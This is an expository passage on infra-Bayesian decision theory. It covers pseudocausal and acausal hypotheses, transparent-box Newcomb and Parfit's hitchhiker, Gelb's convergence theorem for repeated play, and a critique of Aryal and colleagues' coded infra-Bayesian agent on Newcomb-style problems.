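The table below applies both conditions to the problems covered so far, assuming a perfect predictor and a belief function that contains only the true result of each policy. The last column gives an outcome that Condition P would add to another policy's set.

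| Problem | Condition P | Gelb's condition | Added outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Holds | Holds | None |
| Counterfactual mugging | Holds | Holds | None |
| XOR blackmail | Holds | Holds | None |
| Blackmail by a program that can't be stopped | Fails | Holds | An agent that would pay gets no threat |
| Transparent boxes, prediction about an empty box | Fails | Holds | An agent that one-boxes only if full gets $1,000,000 |
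| Transparent boxes, prediction about a full box | Fails | Fails | An agent that one-boxes only if full gets $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Fails | Fails | A man who would pay stays in the desert |

When only Condition P fails, the added outcome is better for the agent than the one its policy would actually produce. When both conditions fail, the added outcome is worse and hides the advantage of the best policy.

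Kosoy and Appel also count Death in Damascus as pseudocausal, including a version in which the agent can pay for a random coin to escape Death. The agent's first action there shows whether the prediction was right.

Appel's rule is that a perfect predictor causes trouble when the agent has to make a good situation worse to bring that situation about, but not when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it.

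In both transparent versions, the agent's sacrifice is to leave $1,000 behind. When the prediction concerns an empty box, the sacrifice makes a bad situation worse, and a wrong prediction puts the agent in that situation, where it can contradict the prediction. When the prediction concerns a full box, the sacrifice makes a good situation worse, and a wrong prediction keeps the agent out of that situation. Refusing to pay the blackmailer who runs a program is a harmless sacrifice, like the one in the empty-box case, because it makes being threatened worse but stops the threat from arising. Paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is a troublesome sacrifice, like the one in the full-box case.

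### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel distinguish three main classes of hypothesis. A causal hypothesis comes from a set of environments. Running a policy in every environment in the set gives the possible results under that policy, some of which may include Nirvana. A pseudocausal hypothesis comes from the same procedure, except that one discards every result with any chance of Nirvana. An acausal hypothesis also excludes Nirvana but doesn't have to satisfy Condition P, so it may not come from any set of ordinary environments.

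Appel's later reworking of the theory gives a simpler picture, in which the classes differ in what Murphy chooses:

- **Causal:** Murphy chooses an environment, which has a response to anything the agent does.
- **Pseudocausal:** Murphy chooses a complete course of events, including the agent's actions. If the agent departs from it, the result is a contradiction.
- **Acausal:** Murphy chooses a course of events labelled with a policy, and the agent's real policy rules out every course with a different label.

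In the transparent-box problem where the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, three outcomes are possible: the agent takes a full box, takes an empty box, or takes both boxes when one is empty. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full can rule out the second outcome, because it would never take an empty box. It can rule out the third only if outcomes are labelled with policies, because the third is then labelled "always two-boxes", which isn't its policy. The pseudocausal description lacks this information.

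Two theorems connect pseudocausal and causal hypotheses. By Theorem 3.1, adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis in a certain way produces a causal one, and removing it gives back the original. Removing Nirvana from any causal hypothesis also produces a pseudocausal one. This translation makes Nirvana optional.

To build the set for a policy π, the construction takes each possibility that belongs to another policy and follows it until the two policies would act differently, at which point the history ends in Nirvana. If the policies differ only on histories to which the possibility assigns probability zero, nothing is sent to Nirvana, and the whole possibility enters the set for π. Condition P guarantees that it was already there. Without that guarantee, removing Nirvana would leave extra outcomes, such as the $1,000 when the policy is to one-box only if the box is full.

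Theorem 3.2 does the same for acausal hypotheses, but it needs a new kind of environment in which Nirvana can have an infinitesimal probability. Kosoy and Appel call the resulting hypotheses surcausal.

Appel later developed weaker forms of pseudocausality for versions of the theory in which a contradiction is worth 1 and other outcomes are worth at most x. Suppose each belief set is a set of probability distributions, and μ is a distribution in the set for π. The condition is that, for every other policy π′,

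probability under μ that π′ is contradicted ≥ x × distance from μ to Θ(π′).

Here a history contradicts π′ if it contains an action that π′ would not take. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, and the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest member. A misprediction that changes the outcome a lot must therefore have a high chance of being contradicted. In the full-box problem, mistaking an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full for one that always two-boxes changes the outcome completely, so the distance is 1, but the chance of a contradiction is 0. The condition therefore fails for every x above 0, which confirms that raising the value of a contradiction relative to everything else would not help.

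### Three repairs

Kosoy and Appel describe three ways to get the right answer when prediction is perfect.

One is to build in exploration. The agent forms an intention, and a biased coin decides whether it acts on that intention or does the opposite. Omega has to predict the intention before the coin lands, and then fills the box according to what the agent will do after the coin's effect. If the agent's intention on seeing the box differs from the prediction, the agent reaches Nirvana.

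Suppose the coin reverses 1 per cent of intentions. The agent intends to one-box only if the box is full, but Murphy hard-codes the prediction that it always intends to two-box. In 99 per cent of games the box is empty, so the agent intends to two-box and the false prediction goes undetected. In the other 1 per cent, Omega expects the coin to turn two-boxing into one-boxing, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box, which contradicts the prediction and leads to Nirvana. If Nirvana is infinite, a 1 per cent chance of it is enough to deter Murphy.

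If Omega predicts correctly, an agent that always intends to one-box earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average. The second term comes from games in which Omega foresees that the coin will make the agent two-box. An agent that always intends to two-box averages $10,990, so one-boxing earns more even though exploring slightly reduces its average.

If Nirvana has a finite value, that value must be very large. Against an agent that intends always to one-box, Murphy can hard-code the policy of one-boxing only if the box is empty. The agent then gets nothing in 99 per cent of games and goes to Nirvana in the rest. In a single game, Murphy prefers this to a correct prediction unless Nirvana is worth at least $99 million.

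Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy for AXRP, asked how noise in the agent's actions could help if Omega still left the box empty. The repair works because the contents of the box depend on the coin. If Omega responded only to the agent's intention, the agent would still never see a full box. Kosoy saw some justification for the repair, since learning algorithms often need to explore anyway, but she wasn't sure it was a good solution.

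Another repair uses infinitesimal probabilities. Suppose Omega fills the box by mistake with some small probability, and Murphy wrongly hard-codes always two-boxing against an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full. As long as the probability is above zero, the agent has some chance of reaching Nirvana, where the reward is infinite. The problem arises because the agent's value drops suddenly to $1,000 when the probability is exactly zero.

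Kosoy and Appel remove the jump by replacing measures with surmeasures. A surmeasure is a measure with an extra label, "possible" or "impossible", on every history that ends in Nirvana. A history with probability zero can still be labeled "possible", and its probability then counts as infinitesimal. They also define distance so that a surmeasure in which a Nirvana history is possible can't get arbitrarily close to one in which it is impossible. In the limit, the agent still has an infinitesimal chance of seeing a full box and reaching Nirvana. Murphy avoids even that chance, so he predicts the agent correctly.

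This repair needs Nirvana to be infinite, and it makes the mathematics much more complicated, as Kosoy acknowledged. She described both exploration and infinitesimals as "a little hacky".

The simplest repair is to use the acausal hypothesis directly. The agent keeps the belief function with one outcome per policy and doesn't require it to come from a set of environments. Always one-boxing and one-boxing only if the box is full are then both worth $1,000,000. Kosoy and Appel's theorem on updateless decision theory covers hypotheses of this kind, and the infra-Bayesian update rule works for them too.

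However, a learner may not be able to build such a hypothesis from a step-by-step model of the world. Appel later proved that any sufficiently well-behaved model in which hidden states change in response to actions produces pseudocausal beliefs, even if some actions lead to contradictions, as in Gelb's model. Therefore, no choice of states in such a model will capture the full-box problem. The agent would also have to update the initial state on its own policy before anything happens, which amounts to assuming that the world already reflects that policy.

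### Is the problem unfair?

Without these repairs, infra-Bayesianism solves a very large class of the paradoxes, but not all of them. Kosoy said in the 2021 interview that it "basically solves all the paradoxes", but she narrowed the claim to that class almost at once and later explained why the theory fails with transparent boxes. Among the problems Gelb compares, the transparent-box problem is the only one the theory gets wrong even in the long run. Gelb says functional decision theory gets all of them right, and she describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to it that has the advantage of running as code in a learning agent.

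One could also say that the problem is unfair, so failing it doesn't count. Defenders of causal decision theory have made a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky replied that Newcomb's problem is fair because the payoff depends only on the action the agent takes, whatever reasoning led to it. On AXRP, Kosoy presented pseudocausality as another possible standard of fairness. Under this standard, the environment may punish an agent for what it will do, or for what it would have done if a coin had landed differently, but not for what it would do in a situation of probability zero. Kosoy thought this might be a good enough standard but wasn't sure.

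Pseudocausality is hard to defend as a standard of fairness. Whether a situation has probability zero depends on the agent's policy, since an agent that always two-boxes never sees a full box, while one that one-boxes on a full box sees one every time. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker reasonably cares whether the man will pay her after the ride. If he wouldn't pay, the ride never happens, but it would be odd to call her unfair for that reason. The other transparent version also depends on a situation that never arises under the best policy, but the theory gives the right answer there, so nobody needs to excuse it. Pseudocausality describes where the theory works, but it doesn't show that the remaining problems are unfair.

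A better defence is that the failure occurs only if Omega predicts perfectly. Kosoy pointed out that if Omega sometimes fills the box at random, a full box no longer has probability zero, and the problem becomes effectively pseudocausal.

### Statistics and logical causes

A commenter on Kosoy and Appel's introductory post, writing after the podcast, took the failure to suggest that a theory that can handle only pseudocausal environments is about their statistics rather than their inner workings. The commenter thought progress on transparent boxes would probably need the right kind of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

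Kosoy disagreed, replying that the structure of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis reflects the structure of the problem, so the amount of experience an agent needs should depend on how complex the problem really is. An agent that treated its environment as a black box and learned by pure trial and error would need far more experience.

The commenter accepted that the theory isn't only about sampling, but still thought it was a way to find actions that do well across a probability distribution, when the question should be "what logically-causes this program to succeed". Kosoy agreed that this was partly true, because an agent's beliefs have to take a form that it can learn. The agent can't start with "a god-given system of logical relationships".

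Kosoy's requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't fully excuse the failure, because an agent that plays the game repeatedly can observe the relationship between its policy and the box's contents. If an agent that has always two-boxed starts intending to one-box when it sees a full box, a real Omega will begin to fill the box. In Gelb's model, however, Murphy chooses a new hard-coded policy at the start of every episode, so even a long run of full boxes doesn't guarantee that the next box will be full.

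## Transparent boxes with a fallible predictor, played many times

With transparent boxes, the infra-Bayesian calculation fails only if a wrong prediction can keep the agent from ever seeing a full box. Gelb therefore also considers an Omega that sometimes fills the box by mistake. If it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing a full box, it fills the box as before. If it predicts two-boxing, it still fills the box with probability ε. It never leaves the box empty for an agent that would have one-boxed.

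This makes the problem pseudocausal, however small ε is. But whether the agent gets the right answer still depends on how much reward a contradiction gives and how many times the agent plays.

### A single game

If ε is 0.01, an agent that always two-boxes earns 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 on average, and an agent that one-boxes when the box is full earns $1,000,000.

Suppose an agent one-boxes only if the box is full, and Murphy hard-codes the prediction that it always two-boxes. The agent contradicts the prediction in the 1 per cent of games in which the box is full, and gets $1,000 in the rest. If a contradiction leads to infinite reward, that 1 per cent chance deters Murphy, as would an ε of one in a billion. He then predicts correctly, so the policy is worth its true $1,000,000, and the agent one-boxes on a full box the first time it plays.

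In Gelb's model, a contradiction is only as good as the best outcome on the scale. Here the scale runs from a loss of 0 for $1,001,000 to a loss of 1 for nothing. Write β for the loss from getting $1,000 and s for the loss from getting $1,000,000:

β = 1 − 1,000/1,001,000 ≈ 0.999,
s = 1 − 1,000,000/1,001,000 ≈ 0.001.

| Agent's policy | Murphy's most harmful choice | Loss in the model | True loss |
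|---|---|---|---|
| One-box only if full | Always two-boxes | (1 − ε)β ≈ 0.989 | 0.001 |
| Always two-box | Always two-boxes | (1 − ε)β ≈ 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Always one-box | One-boxes only if empty | 1 − ε = 0.990 | 0.001 |
| One-box only if empty | One-boxes only if empty | 1 − ε = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The first two policies tie, as they did with a perfect predictor. Always one-boxing scores slightly lower than always two-boxing, although it actually earns about 90 times as much.

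The tie is exact because a contradiction counts the same as $1,001,000, which is what a two-boxer gets when Omega fills the box by mistake. If a contradiction were worth any more, the agent would prefer to one-box on a full box, but it would still greatly undervalue that policy because Murphy would still mispredict it. If a contradiction is worth N dollars, the agent gets 990 + 0.01N dollars on average when Murphy mispredicts it. This reaches $1,000,000 only when N is about 99.9 million.

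Appel found the same weakness in Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who errs 1 per cent of the time. He valued reaching town and keeping the money at 0.5, reaching town and paying at 0.4, and dying in the desert at 0. If the driver correctly predicts that the man will pay, paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. If Murphy hard-codes refusal, the man gets a ride only 1 per cent of the time and then earns N by paying, which contradicts the prediction, so paying is worth 0.01N. Murphy predicts correctly when N is 100, but mispredicts when N is 1, which makes paying worth only 0.01. Refusing is worth 0.005 in both cases. The man still pays when N is 1, but the margin is so small that a slight change to the problem could reverse his choice.

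Infinite reward removes this difficulty, but Appel prefers the bounded version. An agent with a prior averages over several hypotheses, and an infinite value under one of them outweighs all the others, however little weight that hypothesis has. The agent could then choose an act only because a contradiction was possible under one improbable hypothesis. With bounded rewards, a hypothesis with a weight of 1 per cent can add at most 0.01 to the value of an act.

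### Many games

Playing the game repeatedly makes up for much of what the bounded version lacks. Kosoy also has repeated play in mind when she asks whether an agent can solve a decision problem. In the AXRP interview, she said that the easiest way to imagine an agent forming a model of a predictor is for it to play the same game over and over. One can then ask which model and behaviour the agent converges to.

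Suppose the agent plays n games, one-boxing only if the box is full, and its loss is the average over all n. Each time Murphy hard-codes the policy of always two-boxing, a fraction ε of the remaining probability mass disappears for all later games. After m mispredictions, (1 − ε)^m of the mass remains.

A contradiction also cancels the losses that came before it. A contribution assigns mass to complete sequences of games, and a sequence that ends in a contradiction has no mass, so nothing that happened earlier in it counts. The order of the mispredictions therefore makes no difference. In the surviving sequence, the agent gets $1,000 in the m mispredicted games and $1,000,000 in the others, so

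mean loss = (1 − ε)^m × (mβ + (n − m)s)/n.

As Murphy mispredicts more often, the first factor falls and the second rises. With two games and ε at 0.01, Murphy still does best by mispredicting both times, but the loss is (1 − ε)²β ≈ 0.979. A second game is therefore enough to break the tie with always two-boxing, which has a loss of about 0.989 for any number of games because Murphy predicts it correctly and no mass disappears.

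With 1,000 games, mispredicting every time is no longer Murphy's most harmful choice. The mean loss is highest, at about 0.037, when Murphy mispredicts 98 times. Ten mispredictions produce a mean loss of about 0.01, and 500 produce about 0.003 because less than 1 per cent of the mass survives that many.

| Number of games | Murphy's most harmful number of mispredictions | Loss from one-boxing only if full | Loss from always two-boxing |
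|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

In the last row, the loss in the model equals the true loss. A single misprediction raises the loss in one game from 0.001 to 0.999 but cuts the loss in all the others by 1 per cent. Beyond 98,901 games, Murphy would lose more from that cut than he would gain from the mispredicted game, so he predicts correctly throughout.

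The agent guards against these losses when it chooses a policy, but it doesn't incur them, because a real Omega predicts it correctly and fills the box from the first game.

The number of games needed depends on how often Omega errs, and no number is enough if Omega never errs. As long as Murphy's best number of mispredictions is close to 1/ε, the worst mean loss is roughly 1/(eεn), where e is about 2.718. If Omega errs once in a million games instead of once in a hundred, the agent needs 10 million games to bring the loss down to 0.037.

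### Gelb's convergence theorem

Gelb proves that repetition has this effect in every pseudocausal problem. Her theorem covers an endless series of episodes, each of the same fixed length, in which later episodes count for less. The total loss is

(1 − γ) × the sum over k of γ^k × (loss in episode k),

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, k starts from 0, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. A γ of 0.999 gives the agent roughly the outlook of one that plays 1,000 games.

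Write T_γ(π) for the true loss of a policy π, when the environment responds to π itself, and M_γ(π) for its worst-case loss in the model, where Murphy chooses the hard-coded policies. Let L* be the lowest true loss possible in one episode. If the problem is pseudocausal, then as γ tends to 1,

the minimum of M_γ(π) over all policies π tends to L*.

The theorem also covers policies that are only nearly optimal in the model. Given a policy π_γ for each value of γ, if the gap between M_γ(π_γ) and the lowest possible loss in the model tends to zero, then T_γ(π_γ) tends to L*.

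The first half of the proof shows that the model is never too optimistic. Murphy can always predict the agent correctly, and he may have something worse available, so

M_γ(π) ≥ T_γ(π) ≥ L*

for every policy.

The second half shows that following π* in every episode brings the loss in the model down towards L*. Here π* is the optimal policy that the definition of pseudocausality supplies. A choice by Murphy counts as harmful if it gives π* a loss above L* in that episode.

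Suppose Murphy hard-codes a policy other than π* and no probability mass disappears. The agent then never contradicts the hard-coded policy, so everything it might experience is compatible with π*. Pseudocausality implies that the hard-coded policy is then optimal too, so its loss is L* and Murphy's choice was harmless. Therefore every harmful choice makes some probability mass disappear.

Murphy could still do lasting damage if he had infinitely many harmful choices, each losing less mass than the one before. But an episode has finitely many possible actions and observations, so only finitely many of his choices matter. The largest amount of mass that survives any harmful choice, α, is therefore strictly below 1.

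In the noisy game, α is 0.99. With a perfect Omega, Murphy can harm the agent without losing any mass, so α would be 1 and the rest of the proof would fail. In XOR blackmail, α is 0.01 for the homeowner who refuses to pay but uses the letter as a warning to treat the house. Murphy gains by mispredicting this homeowner in a single game, but over two games one misprediction causes a mean loss of 0.01 × (1 + 0.006)/2, or about 0.005, which is less than the 0.006 he gets by predicting correctly.

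Now suppose that Murphy makes m harmful choices. No more than α^m of the mass survives, and no loss is greater than 1, so the total loss is at most α^m. The total also can't exceed what it would be if the m harmful episodes came first, where they count the most, and each had a loss of 1. With a loss of L* in every later episode, this second bound is

(1 − γ^m) + γ^m L*.

The first bound is small when m is large, and the second is close to L* when m is small compared with the number of episodes that matter. Given any small tolerance, let K be large enough that α^K is below it. If Murphy makes K or more harmful choices, the first bound keeps the total loss below the tolerance. If he makes fewer, the second keeps it below L* + (1 − γ^K), which tends to L* as γ tends to 1 because K is fixed. Murphy may decide when to mispredict based on earlier episodes, so m can differ between histories, but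 sorting the histories by whether m reaches K gives the same limit.

Together the two halves show that the lowest loss in the model tends to L*. So if π_γ is nearly optimal in the model, M_γ(π_γ) also tends to L*. The true loss T_γ(π_γ) lies between L* and M_γ(π_γ), so it tends to L* as well, which proves the claim about policies.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence for the losses. Its proof implies a loose upper bound on the loss for any problem whose α and L* are known. In the noisy game with γ = 0.999, the two bounds together show only that the loss is at most about 0.165. Murphy's best plan is to mispredict roughly the first 94 episodes, which produces a loss of about 0.035. No single rate could cover all pseudocausal problems, because α can be arbitrarily close to 1.

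Kosoy said on AXRP in 2021 that reinforcement learning theory ultimately needs specific regret bounds with convergence rates, and that she and her collaborators had derived some for toy settings. The series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which includes Gelb's theorem, covers known regret bounds for supra-MDPs, in which the agent can see the current state. Gelb's models of predictors are harder because the state includes the hard-coded policy, which the agent never sees. The first coded agent, by Aryal and colleagues, handles only problems without states.

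Because the theorem is about a limit, it also allows an agent to make many mistakes early on. If γ is 0.999999, an agent that two-boxes in its first 1,000 games and then plays perfectly increases its total loss by only about 0.001, and this increase vanishes as γ tends to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't determine what a nearly optimal agent will do in any particular game.

It also assumes that Omega responds only to the agent's policy for the current episode, and that a bad outcome in one episode doesn't affect the next. These assumptions are natural for boxes of money but less so for a house with termites, and some choices come only once. Appel imagines an agent that dies and comes before Anubis, the Egyptian god who judges the dead. Anubis either admits the agent to the afterlife or has it devoured, depending on what he predicts it would do in some very improbable situation. A wrong prediction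 could get the agent devoured, while its chance to expose the mistake is worth almost nothing if rewards are bounded. Repetition would solve the problem, but the agent is judged only once.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent has the right model. It doesn't show how an agent would learn that model from a broad prior. Even an agent that knows how the game works can go wrong if it doesn't know how often Omega errs.

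Kosoy and Appel considered an agent that knows only that ε is above 0 and at most 0.01. The obvious hypothesis contains an environment for each hard-coded policy and each such ε. But a credal set must include its boundary, so the hypothesis must also contain the environments where ε is exactly 0. Murphy chooses one of those, and the agent fails as it does with a perfect predictor.

Discarding every outcome that involves Nirvana before adding the boundary gives a different result. For an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full, the only new outcome is that it finds a full box and takes it. This gives the right answer, but the resulting belief function isn't pseudocausal, so it no longer corresponds to a set of ordinary environments. Keeping such a set requires a positive lower limit on ε.

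### How far ahead a predictor may look

In Gelb's theorem, Omega looks no further than the end of the current episode. Kosoy and Appel let a predictor look further, as long as changes to the agent's policy in the very distant future have very little effect on the present. Hausdorff continuity is the formal version of this condition.

It requires two distances, one between policies and one between sets of possible outcomes. Two policies that first differ at time t are a distance γ^t apart, so policies that agree for a long time are close together. The distance between histories is defined in the same way, and the distance between probability distributions also gives little weight to late differences.

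The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Kosoy and Appel apply it to the sets that a belief function assigns to different policies. They count only possibilities without Nirvana, and they leave out some very large a-measures that the sets include for technical reasons but Murphy never needs. The condition is that as two policies get closer, so do their sets. If the agent slightly changes its policy, Murphy should need to change the environment only slightly to keep the agent out of Nirvana.

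The Omega that looks 100 rounds ahead meets this condition. If the agent changes its plan for round one million, the first affected box is in about round 999,900. The two policies are γ^1,000,000 apart, and the outcomes are at most about γ^999,900 apart, which is larger by a factor of γ^(−100), or about 2.7 when γ is 0.99. This factor is the same however late the change comes, so the distance between outcomes shrinks along with the distance between policies.

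Omega may even look at the agent's entire future, as long as distant rounds matter less and less. For example, it could give each round half the weight of the one before when it sets the probability of filling the box. A change 20 rounds ahead would then alter that probability by about one in a million.

Omega violates the condition if it fills the box only when the agent will one-box forever. The later an agent plans to switch to two-boxing, the closer its policy is to always one-boxing, but its box is still empty in round one.

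Without the condition, there may be no best policy. The best policy against the Omega that demands one-boxing forever is to comply, but some other predictors that look infinitely far ahead leave the agent with no best policy. Suppose that Omega fills every box only if the agent will, in at least one round, walk away without taking anything. The agent should take both boxes in all the other rounds and postpone walking away, because discounting makes the loss smaller the later it comes. Whatever round the agent picks, the next one would be better, but if it postpones forever, every box is empty.

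Kosoy and Appel call a plan that stops after some finite time a policy stub. They use Hausdorff continuity to prove that an agent's beliefs about all its stubs determine its beliefs about all its complete policies, and vice versa. This means an agent can find out what a predictor responds to by committing itself for limited periods, although no limited commitment would satisfy an Omega that demands one-boxing forever.

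## A coded agent tested on Newcomb's problem

The results so far are calculations and proofs about ideal agents. Aryal and colleagues wrote a program that carries out the infra-Bayesian calculation and tested it on Newcomb's problem and others. They describe it as the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. RLC's 2026 workshop on the conceptual foundations of reinforcement learning, *Finding the Frame*, accepted their paper. The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so every round offers the same choice.

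### How the program works

The program stores a set of a-measures as a list of its relevant corners. These are enough to find the lowest value over the set, because an a-measure's value is linear and the minimum therefore occurs at one of them. For example, if the agent knows only that a slot-machine arm pays out with a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.7, two a-measures are enough to score the next pull, one for each end of the range.

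The simplest belief is a single a-measure, which represents an environment the agent knows exactly. The program can combine beliefs by averaging them with prior weights or by putting them into one set for worst-case evaluation, and it can combine the results again.

A separate part of the program, the world model, specifies how to calculate probabilities in a given kind of problem. For slot machines, it records only how often the agent has pulled each arm and how often that arm has paid out, because the order of independent pulls doesn't matter. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to payout probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, then sees two payouts in three pulls. The probability of this sequence is 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.063 under the first hypothesis and 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147 under the second, so the weight on 0.7 rises to 70 per cent.

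Policies may be random, so there are infinitely many of them. The program therefore uses a finite grid of candidates and repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the worst-case expected reward of every candidate policy.
2. It selects the policy with the highest score, draws an action from that policy, and passes both the policy and the action to the environment.
3. It updates its belief on what it observes, using the infra-Bayesian rule.

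Aryal and colleagues first checked the program on four ordinary problems with two slot-machine arms. They gave it a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses that a Bayesian agent used, and the two agents behaved identically.

### The Newcomb experiment

The transparent box always holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
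|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent's policy is to take one box with probability p. The predictor reads p and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It predicts one-boxing with probability

q = (2α − 1)p + (2 − 2α) × 0.5.

One can think of this predictor as sampling its prediction from the agent's policy with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise choosing it by a fair coin toss. If α is 1, it always uses the policy, and if α is 0.5, it always uses the coin.

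The expected reward is 10q from the opaque box, plus 1 − p from the transparent box. Substituting for q gives

expected reward = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

For a fixed α this is a straight line in p, so the best policy is at one end. If 20α is more than 11, the line slopes upward and the agent should always take one box, and if 20α is less than 11, the agent should always take both. At α = 0.55, every policy earns 5.5.

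| Accuracy α | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 1 |

For a small prize s and a large prize L, the threshold is 0.5 + s/(2L), so it depends only on the ratio of the prizes. Prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 give the 50.05 per cent found earlier. Aryal and colleagues use a smaller ratio of L to s, which moves the threshold far enough above 0.5 to be visible on a graph.

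The program's results are averages over 1,000 episodes at different levels of the predictor's accuracy. The agent consistently took both boxes when accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above, and its average reward matched the best possible. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes at every level and earn only 1 against a perfect predictor.

### What the experiment tests

The agent has nothing to learn in this experiment. Its world model contains the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues say that its measures don't change in response to observations. The 1,000 episodes therefore only average out chance. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, by contrast, Gelb repeats the problem to study learning.

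The worst-case rule probably has no effect here either. Aryal and colleagues don't state how many a-measures the agent's belief contains, but they say that a single a-measure corresponds to knowing the true environment exactly, which this agent does. They also note that with one a-measure, the worst case is the ordinary expected value. In that case, the program calculates 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p for each p on its grid and picks the largest result. Any program that did this would produce the same graph, even if it was written without using infra-Bayesianism.

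This is still a special case of the theory, covered by Kosoy and Appel's theorem on updateless decision theory. But the experiment doesn't use the method Kosoy and Appel devised to get one-boxing from a set of ordinary environments. The program lets the belief depend directly on the policy, so it doesn't need hard-coded policies, Murphy or Nirvana.

That method also could not easily handle these random policies, because a contradiction arises only when the agent does something the hard-coded policy would never do. If Murphy hard-coded a policy of one-boxing 1 per cent of the time, the opaque box would almost always be empty, yet neither action would contradict the policy. Murphy could therefore use this policy against an agent that always one-boxes, with no risk of Nirvana.

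The worst-case rule would affect the agent's choice if the experiment were changed slightly. Suppose the agent plays a single game and knows only that α is between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing has a worst-case expected reward of 5, at α = 0.5, and two-boxing has a worst-case expected reward of 1, at α = 1. Tossing a fair coin to decide gives an expected reward of 5.5 whatever α is, so an infra-Bayesian agent would toss the coin. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the same range would use the average accuracy of 0.75 and take one box, for an expected reward of 7.5. Which agent did better would depend on the true accuracy.

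Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent takes the optimal action "for the correct reason", whereas evidential decision theory takes one box without modelling the causal structure properly. The experiment can't support this contrast, because the program calculates the expected reward given each policy, and an evidential decision theorist would calculate the same numbers for the two policies that don't randomise. The theories give different answers in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, where the agent observes something before it acts. Those problems would also test the update rule, which this experiment doesn't use.

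Comparing the agent with a value-based learner raises a similar difficulty. Such a learner would end up taking both boxes here, but it has to discover the payoffs by trial and error. A fairer comparison would use an infra-Bayesian agent that also had to learn, and a learner that assigns values to whole policies, a type Bell and colleagues mention. In this experiment, the second learner would need to estimate only a straight line.

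### Predicting a policy and predicting an act

In this experiment, a predictor with an accuracy α of 1 predicts each option with the same probability that the agent chooses it, but independently of the agent's actual choice. α is therefore not the share of games in which the prediction is right. If the agent tosses a fair coin, the prediction is right half the time. If the agent takes one box 90 per cent of the time, the prediction is right in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of games. A predictor with α = 1 is always right only if the agent doesn't randomise.

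Another kind of predictor foresees the act itself, including how any coin will land. According to *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020), the predictor in the classical problem knows the agent's decision process and all the inputs to it, including any coin toss that affects the decision. Aryal and colleagues' predictor knows the process but not the toss.

The average reward in Newcomb's problem is the same whether the predictor reads the agent's policy or foresees its act. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin. Against a perfect reader of policies, the payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1 are equally likely and average 5.5. Against a predictor that foresees the act, only 10 and 1 occur, and the average is still 5.5. The averages match because both predictors fill the opaque box equally often and two-boxing adds a dollar whatever that box contains. An agent that scores whole policies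 therefore makes the same choice against either predictor.

A learner that scores actions will reliably learn to take one box only if the predictor foresees its action.

Bell and colleagues consider the policy-reading version more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can predict the probabilities of its actions, while the program can at least act pseudo-randomly. If the probabilities are hard to extract from the code, a predictor can estimate them by running the program many times. But a pseudo-random number generator is deterministic, so a predictor that also had the generator's starting value could predict the action. Which version applies depends on whether the agent can keep that value secret.

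### Games in which the agent should randomise

Aryal and colleagues report that their approach also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus, an asymmetric version of it, and a coordination game, though they give no figures. Bell and colleagues supply the payoffs. In Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. In the asymmetric version, the agent still gets 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo. In the coordination game, the agent plays against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise.

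Write x for the probability of the action named in the second column, and suppose that the predictor reads the policy perfectly.

| Game | x is the probability of | Expected reward | Best x | Best reward | Best without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxing | 1 + 9x | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Going to Aleppo | 20x(1 − x) | 1/2 | 5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric version | Going to Aleppo | 20x − 15x² | 2/3 | 6.67 | 5 |
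| Coordination game | Choosing a | 2x² + (1 − x)² | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In Death in Damascus, the agent survives only if its draw differs from Death's, so its expected reward is a curve that peaks where it chooses each city with equal probability. In the coordination game, the agent is rewarded when the two draws match, so the curve bends the other way and the best policies are deterministic. An agent restricted to deterministic policies would therefore do well in the coordination game but always die in Death in Damascus.

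The grid of policies must include one close to the best mixture, but it needn't be very fine. In the asymmetric game, the best mixture is 2/3. With steps of 0.1, the nearest grid point is 0.7, which earns 6.65 instead of 6.67.

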